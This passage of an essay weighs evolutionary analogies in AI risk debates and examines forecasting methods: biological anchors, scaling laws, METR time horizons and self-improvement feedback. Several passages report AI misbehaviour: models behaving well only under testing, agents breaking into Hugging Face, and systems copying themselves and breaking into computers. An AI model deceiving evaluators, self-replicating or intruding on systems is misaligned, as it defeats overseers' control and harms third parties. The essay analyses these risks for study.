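Selection by people can even produce deception. For centuries, farmers in Asia weeded their rice fields by hand and pulled up any barnyard grass they recognised. The plants that looked most like rice survived to make seed, and some barnyard grass is now very hard to tell from young rice, though no plant intended to deceive anyone. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI which hides its selfish aims from its testers must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. A model that behaves well only when it is tested could pass without having any aims,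 and developers would keep it for the same reason that farmers left the rice-like grass. Their stronger argument is that a truly Darwinian explanation needs deception to build up over many generations without the developers finding a way to select against it.

Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

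Passengers also have a strong reason to choose a safe airline, because they would be on the plane when it crashed. But customers have less reason to avoid an AI system whose accidents harm other people, unless the law makes them or the developer pay for the damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was a different company.

### Could AI systems go feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call going feral. If AI systems copied themselves without human control, varied, and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could make them selfish and dangerous.

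Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the goals and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments. They think that AI research is moving towards the second kind. According to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they recommend that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, "absolute and complete".

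They have a good evolutionary reason to want such strict control. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and deleting most copies of a self-copying program can have the same effect. Suppose one program in a million is resistant to deletion, and each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to ordinary programs then grows fiftyfold with each clean-up. After four clean-ups there are about six resistant programs for every ordinary one, even if all the survivors copy themselves at the same rate.

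Boudry (2026), in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that current AI is a long way from this. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had described as edging closer to an ecosystem, reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. The programs in Tierra compete without such tests and have evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. Researchers keep these programs inside a closed simulation.

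In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk production, while developers select AI for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming less obedient, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write code and use the internet has more ways to cause trouble, whatever its goals.

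Their next objection is that thousands of people now copy and change openly released models, so no one directs the breeding. Boudry points out that medieval farmers also bred crops and dogs without a central plan. People with different tastes are still selecting, and he thinks their variety makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same direction. This is a fair reply to the claim that decentralised selection is blind, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a single careless person could release a program that can copy itself.

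Boudry expects that somebody eventually will, by accident or on purpose. He thinks defenders would keep up with feral AI as they have with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Neither comparison is very close. In their joint paper, he and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they copy themselves without mutating. And parasites do sometimes cause extinctions. A fungal disease that people have carried around the world has wiped out dozens of amphibian species.

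In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would allow up to about 300 failures daily.

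The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues accept that this behaviour did not evolve. It meets only some of the conditions on Lewontin's list, because selection requires variation and exact copies don't vary. Müller and colleagues also argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That may be a good reason to regulate self-copying AI now, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

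### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Hendrycks's case would be stronger if bad behaviour grew more common from one generation of models to the next despite developers' efforts to remove it, and if the worse-behaved models won more customers. Boudry and Friederich's case would be stronger if developers regularly retrained or withdrew models that behaved badly, and such behaviour then became rarer.

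As evidence, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later AI systems. Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves, and nobody fully understands how they work. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became selfish, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what people ask.

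Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its developers intend. But developers use such tests to decide what to keep, so both sides should expect the scores to improve, just as a farmer who weeds by eye should expect to see fewer weeds. A better check would use tests that developers had not used in training or selection, or count serious incidents per million hours of use.

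The events of 2026 don't settle the question. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of harm that breeding was supposed to prevent, but OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to shelve a model resemble a breeder's rejection of a dangerous dog. We would need to follow the same kinds of behaviour through several generations of models to tell which side is right.

Rana and Singh (2026) similarly argue, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an open ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessments cover how far a system can evolve. Such an assessment could record how many copies run without a person's approval, how much the copies differ, and whether the differences affect which ones survive.

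### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used human evolution to predict that an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly extend to many new fields, but its alignment would not. He called this the "sharp left turn".

He illustrates both halves with human history. Our ancestors' genes changed slowly for millions of years, and then within a few thousand years people went from villages to Moon landings. Natural selection gave us desires that used to lead to children, but once people understood reproduction, they invented contraceptives.

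*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes the reasoning behind the first half. Evolution slowly built human brains, which learn much faster than evolution adapts, and that learning soon achieved far more than evolution had. AI developers train models by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's weights to reduce its errors. According to the analogy, this slow process will also build something inside the model that learns much faster than the training does.

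Pope replies that the human jump had a special cause. An animal may learn a lot in its life, but almost all of it is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Once people could teach their children and copy one another, what they learned began to accumulate.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each generation learns an amount L for itself and keeps a fraction f of what the previous generation knew:

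next generation's knowledge = f × previous generation's knowledge + L

If f is below 1, knowledge eventually levels off at L/(1 − f).

| Fraction passed on | Where knowledge levels off |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 lifetime's learning |
| 0.5 | 2 lifetimes' learning |
| 0.9 | 10 lifetimes' learning |
| 0.99 | 100 lifetimes' learning |
| 1 | It never levels off |

Raising the fraction from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies knowledge tenfold within a few hundred generations, even if nobody's brain gets better at learning. So a sudden rise in human abilities doesn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

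Pope thinks AI training has no such bottleneck. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that determine the model's behavior, and developers can copy those weights exactly. No stage of training discards billions of steps of learning, so a jump can't come from ending such a loss.

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The prize prompted a reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, which argues that his account of evolutionary history is misleading. The contrast between life before and after culture is certainly too sharp, since many animals learn from one another. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and some songbirds have local dialects. In the model, f was above zero long before humans existed, so Pope still has to explain why it rose so much in our species. If the cause was a change in the brain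 that made language possible, then a small improvement in the learner led to a huge gain in ability, which is closer to what Soares expects of AI.

Another answer, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about AI. If it did, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. That is generally right, but the explanation still affects what the case is evidence for. Hesse and Bartha required that the connection that produced the result in one case also hold in the other. If the human jump came from passing on knowledge, it supports a forecast of a jump in AI only where AI systems are still losing what they learn.

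AI systems do lose some of what they learn. When a model works out how to fix an unfamiliar program, the discovery is normally lost at the end of the task unless somebody saves it in notes or uses the record for training. Pope's argument therefore applies better to training than to use. We could test how much this remaining bottleneck matters by giving agents a permanent memory and measuring how much more they achieve. A jump in capability could also come from a source with no parallel in evolution, such as AI systems taking over much of AI research.

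The second half of Soares's claim needs separate evidence, because a jump in ability would not by itself make a system misaligned. Nobody supervised human evolution or could correct our desires when contraception appeared, whereas developers can retrain a model that misbehaves. They would have less time to do so if its abilities grew very quickly, and they can't test it in situations it can't yet reach. Human evolution is also a single case, so it can suggest that a sharp left turn is possible but not how often one would happen.

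### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate when AI would transform the world. She treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, then asked when developers could afford that much. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the answer depended on how quickly algorithms improved, how quickly computing became cheaper and how much more companies were willing to spend.

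Since nobody knows how much computation it took to "train" the brain, Cotra used six estimates, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. If a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra thought machines would learn less efficiently than brains, and her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ operations.

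The evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons, and Cotra's median estimate was about 10⁴¹. Over a billion years, that averages roughly 3×10²⁴ operations a second for all the animals alive at the time, most of them tiny worms. The other four anchors lay between this one and the lifetime anchor. She combined all six, giving the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

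The largest published estimate for training one model is about 5×10²⁶ operations. The evolution figure is 2×10¹⁴ times larger. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach it in about 20 years:

ln(2×10¹⁴) / ln 5 = 32.9 / 1.61 ≈ 20

This calculation assumes the growth can continue. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper in those 20 years, the final training run would cost 200 billion times as much as one today. If a run today costs 100 million dollars, the final one would cost more than 100,000 times what the world economy produces in a year.

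Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this approach "the trick that never works". He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also thought researchers would find a more efficient method before they had enough computing power for the inefficient one, so he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

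Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that it had most of the specific weaknesses critics had found, but thought the anchors could still give rough limits on the date. The evolution figure, for example, would be an upper limit, because someone with that much computing power could in principle repeat evolution's search.

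The estimate of the computing needed to replicate evolution is less secure as an upper limit than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that animals evolved in a rich physical world, which could take far more computing to simulate than the estimate allows for. Evolution may also have been lucky to produce intelligence. Anyone making the estimate must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't tell from our own case how many planets it failed to evolve on.

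AI systems have since achieved a great deal with far less computation. By May 2026 the research organisation METR had estimated that the best model it had tested could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That doesn't contradict an upper limit of 10⁴¹, but it shows how little we can infer from the limit about what AI can do with less computation. The raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ was too low to mark the arrival of human-level AI. The largest training runs have used hundreds of times as much, yet nobody has shown that a model can do everything a competent adult can.

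### Why the forecast was probably too late

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* judged that Cotra had been right about a lot. She correctly expected progress to come mainly from more computing, and her estimates of how fast spending would rise and prices would fall were close. The new method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, but he was probably right that AI would arrive earlier than she forecast.

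Her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected training resources, counting both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but they grew about 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten describes the forecast as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². Growth of that size would take about 22 years at the rate she expected and about 12 years at the actual rate.

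| Growth per year | Time to grow 10¹²-fold | Date if the count starts in 2020 | Delay if the target is 1,000 times higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 | 5 years |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 | 3 years |

The higher rate brings the date forward by ten years. Making the biological target a thousand times larger moves it by only three to five. Most of the public argument was about the anchors, but the date depended more on a rate of progress that biology can't supply. (If the growth slows, both dates are too early, and no one knows whether a factor of 10¹² is the right one.)

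Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match the first program fell by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a result nobody has achieved yet. Efficiency at the leading edge improved about threefold a year. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the choice of task, since recognising those images was already fairly easy and left less room for improvement. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts.

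## Are the regularities in AI progress laws?

The date in Cotra's forecast depended largely on a trend, how fast algorithms improve. Other AI forecasts extrapolate from regularities that people call laws, though the three best known of these regularities have little in common.

| Name | What it describes | Does it include a rate over time? | What has to continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore's law | The number of transistors on a chip | Yes, a doubling about every two years | Investment and better manufacturing in one industry |
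| Law of accelerating returns | Progress in many technologies | Yes, exponential growth | A new technology must replace each one that reaches its limits |
| Neural scaling laws | How a model's errors fall as computing power, data and size increase | No | Developers must use similar models, data and training methods |

Only the scaling laws have the conditional form that Popper expected of a law, and they hold over a narrow range of conditions.

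### Moore and Kurzweil

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about once a year. In 1975 he revised his doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and an Nvidia processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is an average of one doubling every two years for more than half a century.

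The growth in chip speeds seemed just as reliable for a long time. Intel's 1971 processor ran at 0.74 megahertz and its fastest chip of 2004 at 3.8 gigahertz, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, speeds would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6 gigahertz, because engineers could no longer raise the speed much without overheating the chip. In 2004 both trends looked equally solid on a graph, and a forecaster had to know what was driving each one to tell which would last.

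Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns generalises from many such trends. He traced the cost of computing back to 1900 through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology reached its limits, but another took over, so the cost kept falling. This is a fair description of computing in the twentieth century, but the law includes no conditions under which a replacement will fail to appear, and sometimes no replacement appears. Passenger travel sped up from horses to trains to jets, but airliners have cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour since the late 1950s, apart from a few supersonic ones that airlines gave up.

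Kurzweil could answer that his law concerns only information technology. There is a reason for that restriction, since engineers can store a bit in an ever smaller device but can't shrink the passengers in a vehicle. But chip speed is also a measure of information technology, and it stalled. He could reply that computers kept improving by doing more calculations in parallel, but then the law covers only whichever measure is still growing.

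### How a scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and about 2.1 when p is 1/8. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the average loss falls as a power of the computing used in training:

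L = a / C^0.05

L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a is a constant. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude.

The formula contains no dates, so a forecast based on it also needs an assumption about how fast computing will grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about nine years. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would take 20 years, even if the scaling law still held.

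Kaplan and colleagues also used their results to advise developers how to spend a larger budget. With ten times as much computing, they recommended a model about five times larger but less than twice as much training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different conclusion, using this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to more than 400 training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Since α and β were nearly equal, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. With ten times the computing,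 each would grow about 3.2-fold.

They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | Score on a broad exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 1.94 | 67.5% |

The smaller model performed better. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to a model during training. Developers lower this rate over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for short runs as for long ones, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. Later researchers traced more of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had counted the parameters of small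 models. In 2024 a group at Epoch AI refitted part of the DeepMind data and estimated β at 0.37, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28.

Researchers can still use scaling laws to make precise predictions when the conditions stay fixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. This was a stricter test than any of Moore's law, because OpenAI chose the conditions and then checked the result.

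### From fewer errors to abilities

The two losses in the table mean that Chinchilla typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14.4 per cent, and Gopher about 13.6 per cent. Few people would guess from this difference that Chinchilla would score seven and a half points higher than Gopher on an exam.

A model's abilities can seem to jump suddenly even when its progress is smooth, partly because many tasks require a run of correct steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 12 per cent of such tasks. At 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. Some abilities also get worse for a while as models get larger. OpenAI described a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds rather than its result. Larger models had done progressively worse on it until GPT-4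 reversed the trend.

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which can make them much better at programming without improving their predictions of ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this kind of training are still mostly unpublished, so the best-established formulas leave out a major source of recent progress.

Predicting social effects from AI's abilities requires another bridge principle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. Those years included some of the fastest progress in AI. The executives expected larger effects later, and they may be right, but they could not calculate how much larger from any formula for prediction error.

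### METR's time horizon

METR measures abilities more directly. It times skilled people on software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks several times each. If t is the time a task takes a person, METR assumes that a model's chance of success is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h and β are numbers fitted for each model (this β is unrelated to Chinchilla's). When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can work unattended. The chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third.

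In January 2026 METR (2026) published revised horizon estimates based on 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, 320 minutes. The predicted growth rate depends on where the trend line starts.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon 18 months after 320 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 37 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 97 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 388 hours |

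The first forecast is about one working week and the last is nearly ten. All three come from the same table, and no law determines which starting year is right. The best reason to prefer the later starting year would be a known change in the cause of the trend, such as the spread of reinforcement learning, and evidence that the change will continue.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's earlier set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new set shortened it to 131 days, mainly by lowering the scores of old models and raising those of recent ones.

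In March, METR (2026) reported that a mistake in its fitting method had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but this figure was sensitive to which tasks METR included and how it scored them. Without the tasks that METR had made public, it fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. It fell to 9 hours when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, even though this raised the model's success rate, because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its halfway point towards longer tasks. METR considered the small number of tasks a bigger problem than any of these, since choosing different tasks could often double or halve the result.

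An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the doubling time, and a factor-of-two error in the horizon moves a forecast date by only one doubling time. Errors that differ between weak and strong models can distort the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range largely during 2024, so the scale itself may account for some of the speed of the fastest trend. But the horizon also grew from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days in the harder range. Nguyen and Fithian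 don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the measurements, has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, was already at that limit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth remained exponential on work that a computer can check, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

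Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is wide in practice. He compared forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research, and found that the length of task its models finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Four months at one company is a short record, but someone forecasting the automation of research should still give more weight to research tasks than to programming tests, even if the tests produce a smoother line.

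### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis has long objected to Kurzweil's exponentials, arguing that exponential growth in nature is the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced meadow multiply freely at first, then more slowly as the grass runs short, and their number levels off. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves but expects new ones to keep the total growing. Modis replies that a series of S-curves eventually forms a larger S-curve.

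The early data can seldom settle this. If E is the value on an exponential curve and K is the ceiling, the matching S-curve is:

S = E / (1 + E/K)

| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve, as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% | 80% |

If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, as METR's could, a single measurement can't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve until the S-curve reaches its turning point, halfway to its ceiling. Several measurements together would distinguish them sooner, unless they shared the same error. The early data don't reveal the ceiling either. Doubling the ceiling delays the turning point by one doubling time, so two people whose estimates of the ceiling differ a thousandfold disagree about when the turning point will come by only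 about ten doubling times. At METR's fastest rate, that is less than two and a half years.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve matched the results closely and put the turning point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around 100 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling near 200 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, and Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. The lowest of METR's alternative figures for Opus 4.6 is still twice that ceiling.

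This rules out one S-curve, but another with a higher ceiling could still fit. Ge and colleagues had said that data alone can't exclude either kind of growth, and that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. They also proposed a cause in their second model, where the basic abilities of language models and their skill at step-by-step reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the two multiply. The product looks exponential for a while, then flattens unless researchers find something new. The fitted turning point for reasoning was June 2026, so the growth that METR reported in November is some evidence against the model's dates, but not against the proposed cause.

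METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing and because estimates of a ceiling change wildly with small changes in the data. The second is a good reason not to publish one, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

To learn more than the curves can show, Cunningham and colleagues examined a mechanism. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. They asked how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They wrote the condition as a product:

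return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They estimated the first factor as 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year, so 10 per cent more effort should eventually yield about 10 per cent more efficiency. They estimated the third as about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms must become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise that score by one point. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

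Their estimate was about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, and 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At that strength, a gain of one point leads to a further gain of about 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, so the total levels off at about 2.3 points. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold in terms of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. It also points out that AI research could cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be fast below it.

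The inputs are rough. Staff probably overestimate their own gains, which would make 9 per cent too high. But that figure is also an average, so it could understate the recent effect. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent effect would be 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the formula, with research effort unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated 9. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

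Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

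Staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for its predecessor a few months earlier. If these reports are accurate, the doubling exceeds Cunningham's threshold as long as the new model is less than about five points better than its predecessor. Informal polls of enthusiastic users are weak evidence, but the calculation shows what to measure next.

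Even feedback above the threshold might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get rapidly better at tasks with checkable answers while other work lags, much as METR found in November. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and that a finite-time singularity requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. Yakovenko made a similar point about population growth and the length of a human life. In AI, a round includes experiments and training runs, which can take months.

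### When trends beat experts

Extrapolating trends without a mechanism to explain them has worked fairly well in AI. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said. Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. The best chess programs were rated about 1,500 in 1967 and 2,250 in 1983. A straight line through those two points reaches 2,500, a typical grandmaster's rating, in 1988.

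Cotra, too, would have done better to extrapolate the image-recognition trend than to assume slower progress. METR's original study, published in March 2025, put the doubling time at seven months but noted that it might have been around four since 2024. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on the old tasks, a seven-month doubling time gives 137 minutes by November 2025, and a four-month doubling time gives 266. METR measured 289, so the four-month projection was far closer than the S-curve that three academics published in February 2026.

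In hindsight, it is easy to find trend lines that predicted progress well, but one for the game of Go did not. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world's best player in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016. DeepMind had combined the usual search methods with deep neural networks, which earlier programs lacked. Nobody could have foreseen this change from the programs' ranks alone, but in December 2014 two groups of researchers had published neural networks that could often predict an expert's next move.

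## When does physics set a limit that a forecast must respect?

Deep neural networks proved a forecast about Go wrong, but physics rules out some forecasts no matter what anyone invents. A forecaster who relies on physics needs to distinguish a bound, which nothing can pass, from a binding constraint, which is the limit people reach first and so determines what happens. For a courier crossing London, the speed of light is a bound, but traffic is the binding constraint that determines the delivery time.

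Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 1,000 loaves a day, ovens for 600 and staff for 400. It will bake 400, and buying more flour won't change that. If the owner hires more bakers, output rises to 600, the most the ovens can handle. A forecast of 5,000 loaves a day from the present flour supply is certainly wrong, but the flour supply alone doesn't tell us whether to expect 400 or 600.

### Waste heat

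Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it to space. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, asked how long energy use could keep growing given that constraint. In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he noted that energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. For the world, he chose a slightly lower rate of 2.3 per cent because it makes energy use grow tenfold every century.

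The world now uses about 2×10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. At Murphy's rate, the first figure reaches the second in:

ln(1.2×10¹⁷ / 2×10¹³) / ln 1.023 = 8.70 / 0.0227 ≈ 380 years

The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does today. Radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet's radiating temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), from 255 K to about 303 K. The surface would warm by roughly 50°C or more.

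Waste heat would cause trouble much earlier. At 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, it would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have put into the air so far.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3% | 180 years | 380 years |
| 1.7%, the growth in 2025 | 240 years | 520 years |
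| 1% | 410 years | 870 years |
| None | Never | Never |

Balbi and Lingam (2024) did a fuller calculation for Earth-like planets in general and reached a similar result. If energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, such a planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

Changing the source of energy doesn't help much. Fusion would provide almost unlimited fuel, but its heat would still have to leave the planet. Solar panels add little heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but sunlight is limited. Murphy estimated that panels of 20 per cent efficiency covering all the world's land would supply about 7,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would exceed that in about 260 years. Do the Math points out that within 1,400 years, any source on Earth would have to produce more power than the Sun.

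The starting figure hardly affects the result. Murphy began with 12 terawatts in 2011, while a more recent account from UC San Diego gives his starting figure as 18. Using the higher figure brings every date forward by less than twenty years. The growth rate matters much more, and Murphy called his assumptions "deeply flawed" because he wanted to show that such growth can't last. In Do the Math's *Personal Energy Cubes*, he acknowledged a reader's point that American energy use had already departed from the exponential curve in recent decades.

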